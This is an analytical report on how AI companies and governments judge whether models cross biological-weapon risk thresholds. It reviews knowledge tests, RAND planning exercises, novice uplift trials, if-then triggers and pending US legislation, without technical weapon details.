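In a smaller incident, a few contractors gained unauthorised access to several models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. Anthropic closed the access the day it learned of it.

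Neither incident affected the judgement about which thresholds the models had crossed, which shows a limitation of judging models by capability alone. Opus 4 had the same designation on the contractor platforms as everywhere else, but there it lacked the protections that the designation was supposed to bring. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic had treated the model as over the threshold would have overestimated how well it was protected.

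Anthropic's policy is also less demanding about internal models. A Risk Report must cover every publicly released model, but an internal one only if it could pose sufficiently increased risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. Biological ability alone doesn't trigger the requirement for an internal model. The August report did discuss Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that had not been through all of Anthropic's pre-release tests.

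### Misuse below the threshold

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked several attempts to misuse its models. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported that these included cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) described the people in the biological cases as scientists.

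A month earlier, Anthropic had judged its models to be below CB-2, the threshold meant for skilled and well-resourced groups. The disclosure is consistent with that judgement, because people can try to use a model for dangerous research even if it can't replace a leading specialist. But it shows that people with scientific training may find a model worth using for such work before the model reaches the threshold written with them in mind. The blocks also support Anthropic's decision to protect Mythos 5 and Fable 5 against both kinds of risk, since a company that waited until a model was confirmed to have crossed the threshold would have been less likely to stop these users.

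### Who checks the judgement

Anthropic then judged that Mythos 5.1, a later model in the same series, had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. An outside review of the published evidence agreed that the model probably didn't cross CB-2, but criticised how the company had reached that conclusion.

The reviewers' main concern was that Anthropic's case depended so much on a few people. It rested largely on the model's failure to give experts good strategic judgement, original ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these assessments, and only three judged how far the model could help with chemical weapons. With so few, choosing different experts could change the result.

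The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had underestimated the model. They calculated that the people it was compared with had received two to ten times the resources given to Mythos 5.1. AI models often do better on hard problems with more computing time, so a low score might have reflected the limit on computing time as much as the model's ability. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the limit, show how the score changed with more computing time, or explain why the limit was appropriate. They had found no new automated CB-2 test since 28 May 2026, although the models had continued to improve.

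The reviewers' most serious criticism was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings. It had given outside organisations a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other dangers, including the risk that the model would act harmfully on its own. An outside check arguably matters more for biology, where the evidence is mostly expert opinion and the details aren't public. The reviewers suggested that Anthropic give an assessor all the private data behind the decision and let the assessor publish its conclusions. They cited SecureBio's report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports as a model.

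Anthropic's policy requires the company to obtain an outside review only when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing CB-2 would not trigger the requirement by itself. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review of any Risk Report. It had not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz wrote that in the Trust's place he would request one next time.

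## What tests and trials can show about a threshold

Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold requires evidence of what people could do with its help. That evidence can come from exam questions that software marks in minutes or from trials in which beginners work in a laboratory for weeks. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence from theoretical arguments up to uplift studies on biological tasks, which it treats as the strongest. Stronger evidence takes longer to collect, so a company often has to decide before it is available.

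### Knowledge tests

The cheapest tests to run are sets of questions with fixed answers. Ho and Berg's 2025 review for the research group Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, covered the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. Such question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The simplest sets test factual knowledge, and Ho and Berg thought one widely used set often resembled a science quiz.

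A low score on a knowledge test is fairly reassuring, because a model that doesn't know the basics of a subject can't teach them to a beginner. But this holds only if the model tried to answer correctly, since a model that knows the material can still score badly if evaluators count refusals as wrong answers. A high score is much harder to interpret, because the same facts may be in textbooks, and someone who has learned them can still fail at every practical step.

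Other tests ask for written instructions, which are closer to what a user would want but harder to grade. RAND researchers Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried using a language model as the grader in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They found that a model they tested could give relevant instructions for common laboratory procedures, but said they would need a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy before they could decide how well it worked.

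### The Virology Capabilities Test

Troubleshooting tests consist of questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, which usually take experience to answer. The best known is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work and leaves out openly hazardous material. Ho and Berg considered it much more informative about real risk than the other common tests.

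SecureBio compared AI models with expert virologists, who answered questions in their own specialties. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet, but not AI or colleagues. They averaged 22.1%. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done.

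These percentages look low because each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. Suppose, for simplicity, that every question has six statements and that a person has the same, independent chance of judging each one correctly. Someone who is right about 78% of statements would then get about 23% of questions right (0.78<sup>6</sup>), and someone who is right about 90% would get 53% (0.90<sup>6</sup>). So although the model's score is more than twice the experts', the difference in what they know may be smaller.

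A high score on this test is stronger evidence than a high score on a quiz, because it shows that a model can give advice that many specialists could not. It doesn't show whether a beginner would know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer or be able to carry out the advice. A low score would be reassuring, but leading models no longer get low scores.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Evaluators call a test *saturated* when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish a safe model from a worrying one. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the common biology tests. Ho and Berg found that by June 2025, models had clearly passed the experts on most of these tests and were rapidly approaching full marks.

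The Virology Capabilities Test can still rank models, because a model that scores 52% has plenty of room to improve. But the obvious cut-off was the experts' score, and models passed that in 2025. On a companion test about human pathogens, all 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with 31% for experts. A company that used the expert score as its cut-off would now flag all 13, even though some of them differ a good deal in other ways.

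According to METR's essay, written by a co-author of a large laboratory trial, companies used to rely partly on these tests to rule out danger, because a model that did worse than experts probably added little. Models now do better than experts on most of the tests, so the scores no longer clearly rule out danger, and they were never good enough to show clearly that a model was dangerous.

Evaluators can write harder tests, but each new test needs its own cut-off. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI as writing that it did "not yet have an indicative threshold" for a worrying result on a new evaluation, which measures how much of a simulated laboratory project a model can carry out alone. Without a threshold, a company can report that a model has improved but can't use the result to decide whether to restrict it.

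Tests can leave it unclear even whether a new model is more capable than earlier ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) described a highly capable model whose results were mixed compared with earlier ones, with no distinct step up in biology. This comparison doesn't show whether the earlier models had already crossed a threshold.

### RAND's planning exercise

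In a planning exercise, people must combine many pieces of information, which is more realistic than answering separate questions. RAND ran the best-known one in 2023, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen teams of three played malicious groups and wrote plans for a biological attack. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work over seven weeks.

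RAND's main comparison used twelve teams, three for each of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws), and RAND combined the biological and operational scores.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a language model averaged 3.30. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), so a gap at least this large would be quite common if the models made no difference. None of the plans was satisfactory. RAND concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of summer 2023 could help with.

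The exercise was too small to support much more than that. RAND's published figures imply a 95% range for the models' effect of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the exercise could easily have missed a modest benefit. Differences between the teams seemed to matter more than access to a model. Three extra teams with other backgrounds included both the worst and the best of the 15 teams, although fewer judges had scored the best one. One of the two models also refused many questions, which made it less useful for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

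Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that policymakers should not treat the result as conclusive but use it to design better studies. Even a very different result would not have shown that the plans' writers could carry them out, because the judges assessed only whether the plans were workable on paper.

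Planning exercises have continued on a smaller scale. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would produce dangerous new ideas. According to the system card that Turner quotes, the experts found the model weak at combining known concepts in creative ways. OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialised knowledge might, so the result is only weak evidence of what a persistent expert could get from the model.

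### RAND's later argument

Two RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey, came to a much more worrying conclusion about newer models. In their 2025 preprint, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argued that models could already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. They also argued that safety assessments had underestimated the danger, partly by assuming that an attacker needs hands-on experience that no text can supply, and partly by relying on weak tests.

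The two RAND publications don't contradict each other, because the second deals with newer models and they use different kinds of evidence. Mouton and colleagues compared groups with and without AI, while Brent and McKelvey reasoned from examples of what models could do. Examples can establish that a model gives a certain kind of guidance, but a threshold based on uplift also requires knowing how many more people would succeed because of that guidance, which examples can't establish.

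Researchers can test Brent and McKelvey's point about hands-on experience. If beginners with AI succeed in a laboratory much more often than beginners without it, lack of experience is less of a barrier than sceptics thought.

### Uplift trials on paper

Before running laboratory trials, researchers can compare how people with and without AI perform on written and computer-based tasks. SecureBio and the company Scale AI ran the most extensive published trial of this kind. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tests. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from the first half of 2025. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

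With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so this figure is larger than the ratio of the two percentages, which is about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

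The comparison between the two groups of novices is more reliable than the comparison with experts, because the experts had only a short time for each question while the novices in the trial had ample time. Only ten people, all from outside science and engineering, took the short written tests, though each worked both with and without AI.

The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Testing a model by itself therefore gives a poor estimate of uplift, because some of its ability is lost when a novice uses it. That loss may shrink as people get used to working with AI. On one long problem, the novices with AI did slightly worse than those without it, perhaps because the researchers had already given everyone the most useful source.

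A large effect in a trial of written answers shows that people with AI can produce better answers, but not whether they could act on them. A small effect is more reassuring if the participants had good models, enough time and some training in using the models. Otherwise, it may only show that they used the models badly.

### Anthropic's fivefold cut-off

Anthropic had used its own paper trial when it assessed Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The trial measured how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group. Ho and Berg criticised this threshold because Anthropic had published no reason for it.

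The fivefold cut-off was also hard to interpret. The internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%. If scores couldn't exceed 100%, even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold improvement. Ho and Berg acknowledged that the scale might extend above 100%, but Anthropic hadn't published the range.

Ho and Berg doubted that Anthropic had left out every missing detail to avoid spreading dangerous information, because the range of a score would be of little use to anyone planning an attack. They also pointed out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, and suggested that outside evaluations might deserve more trust.

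Despite their criticism, they accepted Anthropic's decision. They thought the published evaluations were weak evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that the danger was plausible enough to justify the precautions. An unexplained cut-off is a bigger problem when a model falls below it, because outsiders can't judge whether the company set it too high.

### Trials in a laboratory

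Only a laboratory trial can show whether beginners turn good advice into working results. In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called for studies with clear control groups and realistic conditions. Researchers have since published two that come much closer to that standard.

The smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common, harmless procedure, five with the internet and ChatGPT o1 and five with only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

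The difference between 60% and 20% could be due to chance. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would still occur about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The Los Alamos team said the study was too small for statistical significance and argued that such work should focus on how AI helps people.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked on five harmless tasks that together represented the laboratory work of producing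 a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The participants resembled the people described in OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. The internet-only group was close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline because it could use ordinary online resources but not chatbots.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected about 27% with AI and 12% without. Both groups did much worse than that, and the expected advantage for AI did not appear.

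Other results were more favourable to AI. People who had it were somewhat more likely to complete four of the five tasks, and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The largest difference on a core task was 68.8% with AI against 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

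### Why "no significant difference" is not "below the threshold"

Given the trial's own numbers, its main result doesn't establish that the models were below a threshold for helping novices.

The success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, a ratio of 0.79, so the AI group was about a fifth less likely to finish. But only nine people finished across both groups, and if two more participants with AI had finished, the AI group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which is the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data. AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

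A significance test checks whether the range includes 1, the value for no effect. To apply a threshold, analysts instead check whether the range extends past a larger number that somebody has chosen as the limit. The table applies four invented limits to the trial. For the limits in percentage points, it uses a 95% range of about −10 to +7 points, calculated from the same nine successes.

| Invented limit on uplift | Range from the trial | What the trial supports |
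|---|---|---|
| Success twice as likely | 0.24 to 2.62 times | Undecided |
| Success three times as likely | 0.24 to 2.62 times | Below the limit |
| Five percentage points | −10 to +7 points | Undecided |
| Ten percentage points | −10 to +7 points | Below the limit |

The same trial can therefore show that a model falls below one limit without settling whether it falls below another. A company that hasn't set its limit beforehand could pick whichever wording suits it.

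The size of the trial determines how wide the range is. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12.3%, and nine or ten people in the AI group would have been expected to finish. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so nearly two thirds of such trials would have ended with "no significant difference" even though the model doubled the odds.

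Active Site had planned its trial for much higher success rates, at which 75 people per group would have been enough. At the rates it observed, a standard approximation suggests that a trial would need roughly 450 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting doubled odds. That is about six times as many people as Active Site recruited for its trial, which cost $1.9 million.

A company's response to an inconclusive result depends on where its policy places the burden of proof. If the company restricts a model only after someone proves uplift, the Active Site result gives it no reason to act. But if it must rule uplift out, as Anthropic's 2024 policy required, it still has to take precautions after that result unless its limit on uplift is high.

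### How long a trial result lasts

A laboratory trial tests the models available when it begins. Companies released four new leading models while the Active Site trial was running, and the researchers published their results about six months after it ended. A company can't wait that long to release each model. The METR essay therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, covering several models at once, with quicker tests in between. This would work only for models whose safeguards a company can still tighten after release.

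A later study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), gives a reason to doubt that the 2025 result describes current models. It reports how SecureBio and RAND went back through the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. In a stage of one task that people could complete entirely on a computer, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choices, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a correct approach at their last attempt.

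Twelve people in the AI group eventually completed that task. The success rate for the hands-on part was 21% with a denominator of 56 and 41% with a denominator of 29. Bad advice from the models therefore caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with poorly worded questions, so a new trial might find more uplift.

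This partly supports Brent and McKelvey, who thought other analysts had overstated the importance of hands-on experience. But the 29 people who made good choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and more than half of them still failed. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching.

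A trial's conditions could also bias its results in either direction. Active Site gave its participants an equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and never asked them to join the tasks into one continuous project. But a determined attacker might work for longer than the trial's eight weeks and put more effort into learning to use the models. In the AI group, 40% of participants never showed a model a picture of their work.

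All these trials tested beginners, so they bear on High and CB-1 much more than on Critical and CB-2. To test whether AI helps experts create something new, researchers would have to recruit teams of specialists, decide what counts as success in original research, and supervise work that could be dangerous. The METR essay calls for pilot studies to begin now.

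## Deciding in advance what a crossed threshold sets off

Evaluators can take months to establish that a model has crossed a threshold. If officials start discussing their response only then, they lose more time and have to argue while a company waits to release the model. With an if-then trigger, the people involved agree on the response in advance. The trigger also needs an observable event and a person or organisation responsible for watching for it.

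Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators need six months to detect a dangerous ability, officials need five months to agree on a response, and companies need three months to carry it out. If an attacker could use the ability after ten months, the response, which takes 14 months in total, comes four months too late. If officials have already agreed on the response, the process takes nine months and the response comes in time. Prior agreement removes only the second step, so it helps little if nobody is watching for the ability or nobody has prepared to act.

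AI companies have written some triggers of this kind for themselves, such as OpenAI's commitment to pause development at its Critical level. But the company that writes the trigger also watches for the event, decides whether it has happened and carries out the response.

### The bird flu alert of 2023

Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, described how a trigger worked during a real alert. In 2023 the White House Situation Room told him that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. If the virus had begun to spread between people, the government would have needed to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

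Panjabi advised waiting. His team had agreed before the alert that sustained spread between people would be the sign of an emergency. They worked with health officials to get data from nearby emergency rooms and compared it with earlier years. Cases were no higher than expected, so Panjabi told the adviser that the president did not need to know yet.

In Panjabi's view, the trigger kept officials from dismissing a real emergency and from escalating a false one. Avoiding false alarms matters for AI too, because a needless restriction can delay medical research.

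Several things made the bird flu trigger easy to use. Sustained spread turns a few infections into a pandemic, and epidemiologists know how to look for it. Emergency rooms were already collecting the data, and earlier years provided a baseline. Officials could soon have corrected a wrong first answer as new cases came in. AI evaluators have no comparable data stream, and a developer who releases a model's weights can't take them back after a mistake. The bird flu alert ended without setting off the trigger, so it shows that a trigger can help officials hold back, but not that the planned response would have worked.

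Panjabi thought the government had not applied the same discipline to AI and biology. Bill Gates had warned that AI crossed several thresholds in 2026, including one for the ability to support a biological attack. Panjabi agreed that AI had crossed a line, but wrote that "nothing followed" because nobody had decided beforehand what should happen.

Others disagree about whether AI has crossed such thresholds. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes Steph Guerra, lead author on a RAND report on safeguards, as saying in August 2026 that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Gates and Guerra may have had different thresholds in mind. With an agreed trigger, they could at least have argued about whether a particular event had happened.

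### From watching data to choosing responses

The National Academies proposed such triggers for this field in 2025, when they recommended that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) develop an "if-then" strategy. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) reproduces the recommendation.

The strategy would track both the data available for training and what AI tools can do. If researchers collected a certain kind of biological data, officials would look for AI models that had gained a related ability. If they found one, they would look for signs that someone was using it to produce something dangerous, or assess the risk that it could help someone develop a weapon.

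Officials can get a warning from new data before there is a model to test. If they track only the data, though, they might miss an ability that a model gained from simpler data. Tracking capabilities as well gives them a second chance to notice it.

Almost every step in the National Academies' examples leads to more monitoring or to an assessment, and none leads directly to a restriction. If a new collection of data sets off a false alarm, the government has wasted some evaluators' time but hasn't stopped any research. The University of Virginia commentary supports the approach for this reason, since beneficial work can continue while officials watch for concrete signs of danger. But the examples don't settle what the government should do if the final assessment finds a serious danger, which is the decision officials would find hardest to make quickly.

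Also in 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative brought together about 25 experts from government, industry and research during the AI summit in Paris. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that participants strongly supported frameworks that tie concrete triggers to predefined responses. They also wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators. Experts who agree on this format may still choose very different triggers.

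*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report dated 8 December, links several hazardous capabilities of biological tools to risk thresholds and to policy responses. This goes further than the National Academies' examples, in which the usual response is to look more closely. The report also includes actions that policymakers can take before a capability arrives, which could shorten the time between a decision and its effect.

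Berke and colleagues found that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in AI-enabled biotechnology, and judged that current governance can't respond to new hazardous capabilities in anything close to real time. So the United States still lacked a working version of what the National Academies had recommended more than a year earlier. Measurement remains part of the difficulty, since even RAND's risk-scoring tool has no agreed cut-offs.

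### Panjabi's three triggers

Panjabi proposed three events as triggers, all signs that it is getting easier to turn knowledge into laboratory work. He deliberately left out an AI system's answer to a dangerous biological question, because knowledge alone doesn't produce a pathogen.

| Event | Measure Panjabi pairs with it | Who might observe the event |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement | Independent testing of models before release | AI companies, outside evaluators, investigators |
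| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems | DNA suppliers and laboratory operators |
| Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remotely operated laboratories and makers of desktop DNA machines | Researchers who run laboratory trials |

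No single organisation is well placed to observe the first event. An AI company can see what a user asks but usually not what happens in the user's laboratory, while a laboratory supervisor may see an experiment succeed without knowing that AI helped. Companies can still catch some cases. Panjabi cites five cases of biological misuse disclosed by Anthropic, which banned the accounts. But Anthropic alone decided what counted as misuse and what to tell the public.

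Independent testers could give an earlier warning because they can examine a model before it is released. CAISI can already do this under agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024, which they later renegotiated. However, these tests measure what a model can do rather than what a person has done with it, which is Panjabi's trigger.

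The first trigger also needs a quantity. As worded, a beginner who rescues one harmless experiment with a chatbot's advice could meet it, although the danger to the public would barely change. Evaluators would need to specify how difficult the problems must be and how many beginners must solve them. They would then face the same questions about baselines and sample sizes as in any other uplift trial.

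The second trigger is much more precise, because an order has a date, a customer and a supplier. It also comes before anyone has made the physical material, so a supplier could still refuse. To recognise the event, the supplier would have to screen the order and know that AI had produced the sequence. The supplier could identify AI-produced sequences by a watermark, an identifying mark that a design tool leaves in its output. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, of which Panjabi is a member, has recommended watermarking and tracing.

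Watermarks would help only with tools whose developers add them. A supplier should refuse a dangerous order from an unauthorised customer whether AI or a person designed the sequence, so a watermark adds little to the safety of that order. It would help policymakers by showing them that people had begun trying to physically produce AI designs of this kind.

The third trigger would probably come last because it depends on laboratory trials, which are slow and, like Active Site's, may end without a clear answer. Officials who wait for proof could therefore act too late.

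Screening can be expanded without waiting for the proof. Panjabi supports doing so, and noted in October that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not moved since January. Experts in the 2025 forecasting survey expected mandatory screening, together with protections on AI models, to reduce the risk considerably.

The other two measures also need to be in place before their triggers occur. Without independent testing, officials may not find out what beginners can do with a model, and without tracing tools they may not recognise an AI-generated sequence. Panjabi's measures are therefore mostly ways to detect a trigger or to reduce the danger in general. In the bird flu case, officials could already collect the data, and the response was a separate, expensive step that they held back until they needed it. A complete AI trigger would need a similar response, such as withdrawing a function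 from the public or stopping a release, and someone with the authority to order it.

### The Viral Uplift exercise

RAND has tested how officials might choose such a response when nobody has agreed on one. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of an exercise called Viral Uplift, with 119 participants who were senior government officials, analysts or subject experts. In the exercise series, participants play the most senior members of the National Security Council at a simulated meeting, where they listen to options from their staffs and recommend a course of action to the president.

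In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

Participants identified better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. The proposals also included monitoring the spread of AI-enabled weapons and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence. Surveillance may have come first partly because the scenario begins after the virus has escaped, when restricting the AI model can no longer prevent the first outbreak. If the exercise had begun with a worrying test result, participants might have put more weight on controlling the model. Surveillance is still a sound priority, since it would also help with a natural outbreak or an attack without AI.

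Participants disagreed about whether it was more useful to restrict AI models or to focus on particular hostile actors. Restricting a model can stop an attacker nobody has identified, but it also affects every legitimate scientist who uses the model. Focusing on hostile actors leaves most scientists alone, but it depends on finding those actors in time and would miss accidents at laboratories that meant no harm. The two approaches complement each other if, as Sandbrink suggested, each suits a different kind of attacker, but a government with a limited budget would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

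Their recommendations consistently depended on how they answered this and a few other questions. One was whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them fundamentally. Others were at what point a country should escalate, at what point it could deter an opponent, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

None of these questions depends on the details of a particular emergency, so a government could debate them in advance. If it doesn't, its response may depend on who happens to attend the meeting. Role-play can reveal disagreements, but it can't show which side is right, because nobody observes whether a recommendation would have worked.

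### Which responses need a trigger

RAND has also worked on the responses themselves. In September 2025, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, wrote that researchers had done much more to evaluate the danger than to develop practical steps against it. They set out seven strategies that deserved priority. Guerra's team recommended nine in August 2026, which Owens groups by their purpose:

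- controlling access to information that someone could misuse;
- making it harder to obtain the materials for a weapon;
- detecting signs of misuse early;
- deterring people from trying.

Guerra described these as layers that reinforce one another. The team counted public health preparedness as deterrence, which makes sense if an attacker expects health officials to contain an outbreak quickly and so sees less to gain from causing one.

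Some of these responses need a trigger more than others. Better preparedness would be useful in a natural pandemic, so a government has good reason to pay for it even if AI never becomes dangerous in this way. But restrictions on biological data and tools can slow research from the day they start. Guerra proposed tiered access, under which legitimate scientists could still use the data most open to misuse. Even then, somebody has to decide which data and tools belong in the restricted tier, and officials could use a trigger to decide when to move one there.

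Guerra was most concerned about open-source biological tools and data, including those from universities. Drug companies already keep much of their material private. For an open tool, the trigger has to take effect before publication, when the developers may be the only people who know what it can do.

### Who could act on a trigger today

The main federal agreement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, because President Trump prefers that name. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including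 outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

Panjabi objected that companies still largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk, including a biological one, is serious enough to act on. The companies have since agreed on dates for some of their commitments. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to convene an independent board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

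These commitments may put people in place who could notice a trigger, but they don't specify what the trigger is or what response should follow. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reported on 4 December that the "key areas" for the new controls to monitor had not yet been fully defined. An auditor can check whether a company has followed its own rules, but if those rules contain no biological trigger, the company could pass the audit and still have no plan for a dangerous result.

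*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress for regulating the most advanced AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None was law as of 4 December 2026.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The act comes closest to reversing the burden of proof, because a company would have to wait for a decision even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Hashim and colleagues noted that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so officials may already have more influence over releases than the voluntary accord suggests. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding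 federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to verify the models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before the companies used them internally as well as before release, which could reveal a dangerous ability earlier. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The draft is the only one of the three proposals with support from both parties.

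Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government might be able to stop a model but lack the full system of evaluations meant to guide that decision. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

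A narrower bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, said the country needed it to prevent "catastrophic harm". A shutdown order could cut off a model that a company runs on its own computers, but it would do much less about a model that people had already downloaded. If the emergency were an outbreak, the order would come too late to prevent it.

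The accord and the three main bills mainly cover companies that build the most advanced AI, while Berke and colleagues wrote their triggers for biological tools. A university group that publishes a specialised tool has not signed the accord and might well fall outside the bills. RAND's planned Risk Index Observatory could identify such a tool and alert government users, but RAND has no authority to stop its release.

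## Whether a threshold can be set in advance at all

A response agreed in advance is useful only if somebody can also say in advance what should set it off. The case for trying has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Warning signs about AI and biology are ambiguous when they arrive.
2. People judge ambiguous evidence badly when money or politics depends on the answer.
3. Experts can describe the dangerous point beforehand, in terms that other people could observe.
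4. Governments and companies should therefore describe that point, and agree on it, now.

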